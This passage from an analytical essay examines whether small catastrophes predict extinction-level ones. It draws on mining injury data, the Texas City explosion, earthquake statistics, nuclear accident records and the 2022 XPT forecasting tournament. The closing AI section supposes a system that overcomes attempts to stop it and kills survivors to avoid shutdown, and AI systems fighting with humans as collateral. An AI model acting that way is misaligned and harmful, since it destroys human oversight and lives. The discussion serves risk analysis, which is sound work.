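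The limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over that whole time, including natural causes nobody has thought of, which a list of known hazards would miss. It doesn't cover dangers that people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and by the same formula, the chance of surviving that long falls to one in ten or less only if the risk is about 3% a year or more. Surviving those 80 years therefore doesn't rule out a risk thousands of times higher than Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

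Some natural dangers have also changed; a new disease can now spread by air travel, for example. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the old record still helps a little. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must believe that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous, or at least 870 times if the two-million-year limit is right.

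The limit is therefore evidence against extending Steinhardt's curve to 100% for prehistory, but it cannot show that 1 in 5,000 a year is too high today. That would require showing that wars and epidemics are no more capable of killing everyone now than they were 100,000 years ago.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The survival argument may be flawed because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if humanity had gone extinct. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes occur if those catastrophes would have prevented observers from existing. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom) makes a similar point about accidents that destroy planets, since every observer lives on a planet that has escaped so far.

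Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by looking at when the Earth formed. If such accidents were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before an accident could destroy them. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that planet-destroying events from outside causes occur at most once in a billion years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the bias could distort their own limit. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their past. If that step happens at random with a constant chance per year, the correction has a maximum. However slow the step is, the corrected likelihood is never more than

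(1 + μt)e^(−μt)

For a rate of 1 in 14,000, the extra factor multiplies a likelihood of about one in a million by only about 15. This moves the almost certain limit from 1 in 14,000 to roughly 1 in 12,000. For the extended version of Steinhardt's curve, the factor is 41, which makes no practical difference to a likelihood of e^(−40).

The correction is small because, if the extinction rate were high, any humans who survived long enough to become scientists would usually have done so early in their species' history. They would still be surprised to find 200,000 years of history behind them.

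The limit fails if science takes a fixed amount of time to develop. If it takes exactly 190,000 years, every group of scientists has survived at least that long, and only the last 10,000 years are evidence about the extinction rate. The researchers consider this implausible. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, surviving for 200,000 years would take extraordinary luck, and they see no reason to rule out an equally lucky early start for science. They also note that some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only indirect evidence about science, but it counts against a fixed development time.

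Others deny that there is a bias to correct. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post whose author admits to being extremely uncertain, argues that estimates of catastrophic risk should ignore the effect. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) also denies that the historical record misleads us in this way.

How strongly human survival supports a low extinction rate depends on whether we treat our own existence as evidence. If we do, our survival is ordinary evidence for a low rate, because humans were more likely to survive until now if the rate was low. If we instead take the existence of observers as given before looking at the record, we have to discount whatever survival was necessary for observers to exist. In the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, this choice matters fairly little for natural extinction unless science almost never arrives early.

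Observer selection matters even less for smaller catastrophes. It can hide past extinctions, but it cannot explain why nobody has recorded a catastrophe that most people would have survived. When Grilo considered whether the bias affected his data, he noted that a war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it.

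## Whether small events predict large ones where both are recorded

Nobody can check a severity curve that extends to extinction. But a few fields have records of both their small events and their worst ones, so a forecaster can compare predictions based on the small events with what happened. People who study workplace accidents, earthquakes and nuclear power have all argued about whether small and large events belong to the same distribution.

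### Minor injuries and deaths at work

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, published a ratio that safety managers still use. For each major injury, he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Managers took this "safety triangle" to mean that many small accidents come before a serious one, and that removing the causes of the small ones will prevent the serious one. The ratio doesn't support the second idea, because small accidents can be common without sharing a cause with large ones.

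Nobody can check Heinrich's count, because his original files no longer exist. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* attributes this objection to Fred Manuele, who also pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used data on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine with more incidents of some type in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death during a year. The table shows how much each additional incident of a given type multiplied the odds of a death, first considering that type alone and then after allowing for the mine's working hours and the other types of incident.

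| Incident in the previous year | Odds multiplied by, on its own | Odds multiplied by, after allowing for hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Less severe reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable event that injured nobody | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the association in the middle column reflects mine size. A mine with more workers has more minor injuries and more deaths, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. After the adjustment, minor injuries barely predict deaths, but a permanently disabling injury still raises the odds of a death by 37%. Lost working time gives a similar result. Mines that lost more than 100 days to injuries had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that had similar working hours and lost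 none. Mines that lost between 1 and 16 days did not differ in those odds from mines that lost none.

The triangle's proportions also depend on what people count. In the same data, there were roughly 65 lesser injuries but only about 10 events without injury for each disabling injury or fatal year. Mines have to report only certain types of events without injury, such as fires, explosions, floods and roof falls.

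Those events can easily kill people. Per hour worked, they were nearly seven times as frequent in the year before a death as in other years, while injuries with lost days were only about twice as frequent. But this comparison doesn't separate types of mine, and an underground coal mine probably has more roof falls and more deaths than a gravel pit. In the adjusted model, each such event raised the odds of a death by only 2%.

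Companies often combine all reportable injuries into one rate, which mixes the injuries that help predict deaths with a much larger number that don't. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 years of data and found no discernible association between this combined rate and deaths. It also found that the injuries counted in the rate occur almost entirely at random.

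### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal injuries. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and nearly one-third of the industry average. Three workers died there that year, but the official rate leaves out deaths.

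The explosion began when operators restarting the unit overfilled a distillation tower. The liquid reached 158 feet while their screen showed less than 8 feet. Flammable liquid then flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air, and overflowed. The vapour formed a cloud and caught fire.

Many smaller incidents of the same kind preceded this accident. In 15 of the 19 previous startups, the liquid in the tower rose above the instrument's range, although never as high as on the day of the explosion. Between 1994 and 2004, the drum's stack caught fire twice and released six clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level. Managers investigated only two of these eight events as safety incidents, and three of the eight do not appear in any database. Across the refinery, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

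So Tobias would have been right to expect smaller versions of the explosion, but anyone looking for them in the injury record would have missed them. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, explained why. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents mostly hurt one worker at a time. Explosions come from problems such as corrosion, faulty equipment and excessive pressure. Preventing falls can lower the injury rate without fixing any of these problems. BP had reduced personal injuries and mistakenly took this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions.

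Some of this is easier to see in hindsight. The CSB pieced together the drum's history from logbooks, interviews and fire department records because the refinery had exploded. Nobody has searched as thoroughly at refineries that had similar leaks but never exploded, so the history shows there were warnings but not how often a disaster follows such warnings.

The same caution applies to low injury rates. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, executives had flown to the drilling rig partly to praise its workers for having no lost-time injuries, according to Insurance Journal. Two cases like this show that a low injury rate can coexist with a high risk of an explosion, but not that it makes an explosion more likely.

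### Earthquakes in a region and on a single fault

Seismologists have far more data than accident investigators. According to the Gutenberg-Richter law, the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in a region is proportional to

10^(−bM)

where b is usually close to 1. Earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 are then ten times rarer than those of at least magnitude 6. One step of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, or 10^1.5, so a b of 1 gives a tail exponent of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, for energy.

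In *Characterization of the Frequency of Extreme Events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, Pisarenko and Sornette fitted that distribution to shallow earthquakes above about magnitude 5.3, recorded from 1977 to 2000 in several zones. It described the sizes well in each zone. The b-value, which measures how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises, was 1.5 along mid-ocean ridges, where plates move apart, and about 1.0 elsewhere. These values correspond to tail exponents of about 1 and 0.67. Applying the ridge exponent to another zone would therefore predict too few large earthquakes.

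But when Pisarenko and Sornette pooled 4,985 earthquakes from subduction zones, where one plate slides under another, the largest departed from the curve. There were at most 15 to 20 of these, too few to choose between the four formulas seismologists had proposed for the largest earthquakes. Under all four, these earthquakes are rarer than under a simple power law.

With an exponent of 0.67, each tenfold range of earthquake energies contributes about twice as much total energy as the range below it. So if the power law had no upper limit, the average energy of an earthquake would be infinite, which is impossible because the plates move only a few centimetres a year. For whole regions, then, small earthquakes predict large ones well, but extending their power law too far overestimates the very largest.

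David Schwartz and Kevin Coppersmith argued in 1984 that a single fault tends to produce "characteristic" earthquakes near its maximum size and relatively few of intermediate size. They studied trenches dug across the Wasatch fault in Utah and the San Andreas fault in California, where layers of soil preserve traces of earthquakes from long before instruments existed. At a given place, the ground had often slipped by a similar amount each time. Large earthquakes had also been more frequent than one would predict from the fault's small ones.

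Suppose that instruments record one earthquake of at least magnitude 4 on a fault each year. With a b of 1, earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 should occur once every 1,000 years. If trenches show one every 250 years, the rate extrapolated from small earthquakes is too low by a factor of four.

In 2012 Yan Kagan, David Jackson and Robert Geller rejected the hypothesis in *Characteristic Earthquake Model, 1884–2011, R.I.P.*, arguing that forecasts based on it had failed. Forecasts for fault segments around the Pacific had predicted more characteristic earthquakes than occurred. Seismologists had also expected an earthquake of about magnitude 6 at Parkfield in California by 1993, because six similar ones had struck there between 1857 and 1966. It came in 2004 with about the expected magnitude, so this failure counts against regular timing more than against a characteristic size.

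Forecasting failed more seriously before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. Official Japanese forecasters had divided the plate boundary into segments and expected earthquakes of up to about magnitude 8.2. Several segments then broke together in an earthquake of about magnitude 9, which released roughly 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2. People who had taken the natural maximum to be the largest known earthquake on each segment had set it too low.

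The way researchers choose faults can also create the appearance of characteristic earthquakes. Suppose that 100 faults all follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, and that each has a 10% chance of a large earthquake during the period on record. About ten of them will have one. A researcher who studies only those ten will find ten times as many large earthquakes as the law predicts from the small ones, although no fault is unusual.

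Another explanation is that the two records cover different times. Morgan Page and Karen Felzer argued in 2015 that small earthquakes on the southern San Andreas fault may be unusually rare at present. Large earthquakes set off many smaller ones, and the fault has not had one of at least magnitude 7 since 1857. An instrumental record from a quiet period would then underestimate the long-run rate of small earthquakes, and correcting for this could remove the mismatch with the trench record. A few quiet decades of data can therefore mislead a forecaster, even about a hazard people have been exposed to for thousands of years.

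The regional law doesn't show how earthquake sizes are distributed on a single fault. Many faults, each with its own characteristic size, could together produce a power law if small faults were much more common than large ones. Steinhardt's pooled catalogue of catastrophes has the same problem, because a smooth curve for all causes could hide a cause that produces few smaller events. Tohoku and the failed Pacific forecasts are strong evidence against assigning each segment a fixed maximum, but weaker evidence that every fault follows the regional curve.

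### Nuclear accidents and dragon-kings

Didier Sornette, who worked on the earthquake study, later gave the name "dragon-king" to an event that is too large to fit the distribution of smaller events of the same kind because a different mechanism has amplified it. "King" refers to monarchs so rich that they stand apart from the distribution of their subjects' wealth, and "dragon" refers to the event's unusual origin. If catastrophes were often dragon-kings, anyone who extrapolated from smaller events would underestimate how often catastrophes happen.

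Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Sornette applied the idea to nuclear power in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They collected data on accidents at nuclear facilities, using cost in dollars as one measure of size. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell to about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. The median cost had also fallen by a factor of about 3.5 after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

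The largest accidents did not show this improvement. After Three Mile Island, costs had a tail exponent of 0.5 to 0.6, so accidents costing ten times as much were only three to four times rarer. Chernobyl and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 together cost nearly five times as much as all the other accidents combined. Someone who judged the industry by its typical accident would therefore have missed most of the expected cost.

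Wheatley and his co-authors also saw signs of dragon-kings in the costs and in the amount of radiation released. There is a plausible mechanism for them. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so a loss of cooling can melt the core, and the melting can damage the barriers that contain the radiation. After that, the accident can become much worse without another independent failure.

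But a large gap between the worst accidents and the rest is weak evidence for a separate mechanism. If sizes follow a power law with tail exponent a, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the size of the second largest is

r^(−a)

If event sizes follow a single power law with an exponent of 0.55, the largest event has a 28% chance of being at least ten times as large as the second largest. The chance that the second is at least ten times as large as the third is 10^(−2 × 0.55), or about 8%. A researcher who looks for a tenfold gap between any consecutive pair among the four largest events has about a 35% chance of finding one, even though the same power law produced them all.

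The fitted exponent has a similar problem, because it depends on whether the fit includes the suspected dragon-kings. Including them makes the tail heavier, so they look less unusual than they would if they were left out. A forecaster should fit the data both ways and see whether the conclusion changes. The attack on New York was still not an outlier when Clauset and Woodard left it out of the fit to their terrorism data.

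The claim that the tail became heavier after Three Mile Island also depends mainly on Chernobyl and Fukushima. Wheatley and his co-authors estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, depending on the model. That range is wide even though the record already includes accidents of that size. Physical knowledge of how a reactor loses control is better evidence for a dragon-king, because a few extreme costs cannot identify the mechanism that produced them.

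### Weighing partial failures

Reactors have many more partial failures than meltdowns. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that weights each partial failure by the chance that it would have led to core damage. The programme records an event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A reactor loses its outside electricity supply and needs power to keep the core cool. It has two backup generators, each with a 2% chance of failing when needed. If both fail, the crew has a 5% chance of not restoring power in time. With both generators in service, the chance of core damage is

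0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002

Suppose one generator was out for repair when the power failed. The chance of core damage was then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. The other generator started and nobody was hurt, but analysts would still count the event as one-thousandth of a core-damage accident because that generator could have failed.

The table adds up the events from 1,000 years of reactor operation.

| What happened after the outside supply failed | Events | Weight of each | Total weight |
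|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators started | 40 | 0.00002 | 0.0008 |
| One generator was out for repair and the other started | 5 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Neither generator ran, but the crew restored power in time | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The total is about 0.056 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 18,000 reactor-years. One of the 46 events accounts for about 90% of that. A manager who counted all 46 equally could halve the number of events by making the outside supply more reliable in good weather, but this would barely reduce the risk if the dangerous failures remained.

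The weights add much information to a record with no meltdowns. After 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, the rule from the discussion of exposure rejects only rates above 3 in 1,000, more than fifty times the precursor estimate. But the extra information comes from the model of how accidents develop, so the estimate is only as accurate as that model.

The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten had a cause that disabled both generators, the weight of the first row would rise about sixfold. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once. An analyst who multiplied separate failure probabilities would have judged that almost impossible. The method also can't weight a path that nobody has put in the model.

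Adding up the weights can also overestimate the risk, because the analysts treat each observed failure as certain but still assign the usual chance of failure to a generator that started. In the example with both generators in service, the true chance of core damage is 1 in 50,000 for each loss of outside power, but the average weight across all possible outcomes is nearly five times that.

The first report of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident. Even at the lower rate, about seven would be expected, and the chance of none would be roughly 1 in 900. Either the estimate was too high, the reactors became safer after Three Mile Island, or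 both. Precursors can reveal a weak point without giving an accurate accident rate.

### Events on the same causal path

The closest smaller precedent for the Three Mile Island accident occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open while the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation at first but closed another valve after about 20 minutes. In March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which was running at nearly full power. The operators there also misread their instruments, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours while part of the core melted.

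The 1977 event hurt nobody and did little damage. It was informative because it followed the path of the later accident until the operators stopped it. A worker's broken leg at the same plant would have been more severe by the usual measures, but nobody would have learned anything about the valve from it. Davis-Besse had another such event in 2002, which an injury count would also have missed. Inspectors found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid and left only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

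The same distinction explains much of the evidence from other fields. Vapour clouds and overfilled towers were among the events that led to the Texas City explosion, while slips and falls were not. Small and large earthquakes start the same way, with a rupture that either stops or keeps spreading. This is why regional records of small earthquakes predict large ones well, and why the dispute about single faults is largely about where ruptures stop.

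For the dispute between Tobias and the commenter, this means death tolls may be the wrong place to look for smaller versions of a catastrophe. Even a danger with a threshold mechanism can produce many failures that stop before anyone dies, and a forecaster can count those in place of the missing smaller catastrophes. The forecaster then doesn't need the death tolls of an older danger to estimate how frequent these failures are relative to extinction, but does need to know the steps that lead to extinction and the chance of passing each one.

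## How people have judged nuclear war, pandemics and AI

Many people have estimated the probability that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill everyone, although nobody can list every step by which that might happen. Anyone who gives one probability for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity and another for extinction has also implied, perhaps without meaning to, how likely such an event is to stop short of extinction.

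### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of such pairs comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and published in 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on short-range questions. They made individual forecasts, then debated in teams and revised them. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are now dated.

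The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The nuclear figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the experts' total from the same institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the rest from Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results. All the figures are medians for the period to 2100. The last column gives the tail exponent at which a power law from 10% to 100% would produce the same ratio.

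| Danger | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 1.7 |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 15 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear weapons | General experts on existential risk | 7.24% | 0.7% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 42 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | Public (college graduates) | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.7 |
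| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 | 1.9 |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 556 | 2.7 |
| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 | 1.1 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 | 0.6 |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 9 | 1.0 |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 3.3 | 0.5 |

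The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The order reverses entirely because they expected AI catastrophes to be more severe. Their figures imply that one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes.

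The table also shows where the groups disagreed most. Nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability of a catastrophe but more than seven times their probability of extinction, so most of the gap in the extinction estimates comes from how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. On AI, the groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen. The AI experts thought one was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their figures imply a 25% chance that it would end in extinction, not far from the superforecasters' 18%.

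Published fits to war deaths have tail exponents between 0.35 and 0.74, which would imply a ratio of about two to six. For nuclear war, every group except the public gave a ratio of at least ten. Either these forecasters did not extend the curve of past wars, or they thought it bends down sharply at the highest death tolls.

The ratios need some caution because each divides one median by another, and the two medians can come from different people. Perhaps no forecaster had a ratio of 54 in mind. The pathogen figures are even less reliable. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results, explains that the organisers feared spreading dangerous ideas, so they asked about these risks only in separate surveys, without debate or written reasons. Seven biorisk experts completed the final survey and put the chance of extinction from all pathogens at 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters'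 figure.

The ratios also shrink as the period gets longer. For the superforecasters on nuclear war, the ratio is 500 for the period to 2030, 183 to 2050 and 54 to 2100. The chance they give to a nuclear catastrophe grows eightfold from the shortest period to the longest, roughly in line with the number of years, but the chance they give to extinction grows 74-fold. For AI, their ratio falls from 100 to 24 to under 6. A forecaster could defend the AI pattern by arguing that weaker systems can do only limited damage. It is harder to see why a nuclear catastrophe after 2030 should be about ten times as likely to kill everyone as one before it. Larger arsenals might partly explain the difference, but so might forecasters' difficulty in choosing between probabilities as small as 0.001% and 0.01%.

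### How widely the estimates spread

Most of the disagreement is not visible in the medians. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some people answered exactly zero. The AI experts' answers for 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Estimates for nuclear war are somewhat closer together, partly because, as *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds, very optimistic estimates above zero are higher for nuclear war than for AI.

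The wording of a question can change the answer almost as much as the choice of forecaster. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate was 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up survey, researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1 in 300,000 chance), and then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. As titotal points out, at least one of these sets of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller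 effect could change the participants' estimates a thousandfold.

This affects the ratios as well. A respondent who puts a catastrophe at 10% and treats 1% as the lowest sensible answer cannot give a ratio above ten, whatever they believe about survivors. titotal illustrates this reluctance to give very small numbers with an imaginary friend who knows little about volcanoes and so, out of modesty, puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If experts are more reluctant than superforecasters to write very small numbers, some of the difference between their ratios comes from that reluctance and not from their views on nuclear winter or AI.

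A forecaster also cannot build a severity distribution by combining different surveys. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defined a nuclear catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths, and reported median probabilities by 2045 of 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The tournament's superforecasters had given a higher probability than that 1%, 1.83% by 2050, to an event at least eighty times as deadly. The extra five years explain only a small part of the difference. The panels had different members, but they may also have responded to the idea of a nuclear catastrophe without paying much attention to its size. If so, the ratios of smaller catastrophes' probabilities to larger ones' are probably too low within a single survey as well.

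In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament report, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Ngo's point about exposure could also explain this pattern, since someone who thinks that dangerous AI systems don't exist yet should agree with a sceptic about the next few years and disagree about the rest of the century.

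In a later check, the institute found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers did assume a higher ratio of smaller catastrophes to the most severe ones. Among the top fifth on this measure, the ratio for AI was about 21 for superforecasters and 12.5 for AI experts, but these groups had 16 and five members. Predicting other participants' answers is also a different skill from predicting the future.

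The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. One person's three high estimates may therefore come from a single belief about how fragile the world is.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the tournament's lead author, describes a later study of 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI by 2100. A worried group put it at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1%. The groups then estimated the risk over the next 1,000 years of a wider set of outcomes, which included both extinction and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptical group 30%. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. But the second question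 also includes partial disasters, so the comparison can't separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about severity.

### Nuclear war

Forecasters seem to expect few nuclear wars of middling size, even though a war can stop at many sizes because people decide how many weapons to fire and at what. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then. Between those two thresholds, the number of deaths rises about 800,000-fold but the probability falls only eightfold, equivalent to a tail exponent of about 0.15. Between a tenth of humanity and extinction, the probability falls 500-fold. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

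If every nuclear catastrophe begins with an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, these figures imply that about one in eight such attacks leads to a catastrophe. The forecasters therefore expected a small nuclear attack to escalate fairly often but a large war to almost always leave survivors, and a single power law cannot describe both beliefs.

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, more than the combined populations of the United States and Russia. Many forecasters thought that killing so many would require a large number of weapons aimed at cities, or a severe nuclear winter. Some therefore ruled out terrorists, who could hardly acquire hundreds of warheads.

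Nuclear winter could remove the intermediate outcomes of a nuclear war. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, turning a regional conflict directly into a global disaster. Others doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause one. The models depend on the number, type, location and season of the explosions, and on whether soot from volcanoes is a good guide to soot from burning cities. One team observed that most research on nuclear winter seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, but admitted that they might have campaigned because the results were frightening.

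Even a severe nuclear winter might not reach everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters expected a war between great powers to strike mainly the Northern Hemisphere and to spare places such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, says the same of people in bunkers. In 2020 the commenter had suggested that a war could kill everyone through nuclear winter, while Aird had cited the two cities destroyed in 1945 as smaller nuclear catastrophes. Both can be right, because their examples concern opposite ends of the range of severity.

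History offers little evidence for estimating the rate of nuclear catastrophe. Most forecasters said the base rate was zero. Those who counted any hostile use found one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they grouped Hiroshima and Nagasaki together, and some excluded the Second World War as an exception. One event in 77 years would imply about a 10% chance of another by 2030, well above the superforecasters' 4%. Others listed near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimated the chance that each would have ended in war. This resembles the weighting of partial failures at reactors, but forecasters have no engineering model from which to derive the weights, and some near misses may still be secret.

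### Engineered pandemics

Forecasters could start from the historical record for natural epidemics. The teams most often estimated that epidemics killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which extrapolates to about 20–24% by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance to a natural pathogen that kills 10% of humanity. The estimated risk therefore falls by a factor of about 25 at most when the death toll rises from 1% of humanity to 10%. The factor could be smaller because many forecasters thought modern medicine had already lowered the risk of the smaller event. The estimate falls by a factor of more than 500 between 10% and extinction.

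Hanson's formula for unequal resistance could explain this bend. Under it, reducing eight billion people to 5,000 takes a disaster about 14 million times as strong as one that kills a tenth of them. A tail exponent of only 0.38 for the strength of epidemics then gives the superforecasters' ratio of 556. So their forecast is compatible with a heavy tail if the last survivors are very hard to reach.

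The superforecasters thought an engineered catastrophe was about seven times as likely as a natural one to end in extinction. They therefore didn't simply apply the severity distribution of natural pandemics to engineered ones, although their ratio of 80 still makes smaller catastrophes far more common than extinction. Combining that ratio with Ord's 1 in 30 gives between two and three engineered pandemics per century that kill at least a tenth of humanity, or more than one if only half of Ord's figure is extinction. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate but finds this implausible has to assume a lower ratio.

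An engineered pandemic could have an intermediate outcome for several reasons. The pathogen can spread well but kill few of those it infects, its makers can fail to achieve what they intended, and governments can contain it. Williams reports that forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and about whether anyone would succeed in using it. Intermediate outcomes are less likely if someone who wants no survivors uses a pathogen that spreads worldwide before people notice it. In 2020 the commenter pointed to the maker's aim, while Aird expected that even a very deadly pandemic would usually leave survivors.

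Apart from exposure, forecasters also attributed the rarity of small attacks to the drawbacks of biological weapons, which are hard to aim, costly to develop and have little history of success. They expected most states and terrorists to choose something else. Most teams used a base rate of zero for most kinds of biological attack. The exception was state attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, for which they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

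This argument lowers the overall risk, but it may also change the shape of the severity distribution. Being unable to aim a pathogen deters a general who wants to defeat one country, but it matters much less to a group that wants to kill everyone. If people with limited aims drop out, there are fewer small attacks, and the remaining attacks are more likely to come from people trying to kill as many as possible. The absence of small attacks so far would then be weaker evidence against extinction than Tobias assumed. However, such people may be very rare, and most of those who try will probably fail, which would produce small events.

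Experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory escapes and biological attacks, even though the experts thought mass death from pathogens was much more likely than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their general estimates to particular causes, or that the experts were thinking of causes the questions left out, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen. Either way, a few more years of data on small events would probably not settle their disagreement about large ones.

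### AI

In the 2020 exchange, the commenter classed AI as a danger that does not commonly occur on a smaller scale. To kill a tenth of humanity deliberately, an AI system would need to overcome people's attempts to stop it and have a way to kill hundreds of millions. A system that could do this could probably kill everyone else too, and would have a reason to, since the survivors might try to shut it down. A less capable system would probably fail early and kill few people. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants gave AI the highest risk of extinction because it might deliberately hunt down survivors.

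Aird accepted that this kind of AI catastrophe might be more likely to kill everyone than to kill between 5% and 25% of people. He replied that other kinds might be much more likely to fall in that range, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Someone who misuses an AI system usually wants at least some people to live. If the harm is accidental, nothing is trying to kill the survivors. And if AI develops gradually, several systems of similar ability may exist at once, and the others would oppose one that attacked people. But rivalry between systems could also make things worse. Some tournament forecasters imagined AI systems fighting each other for resources, with humans as collateral damage.

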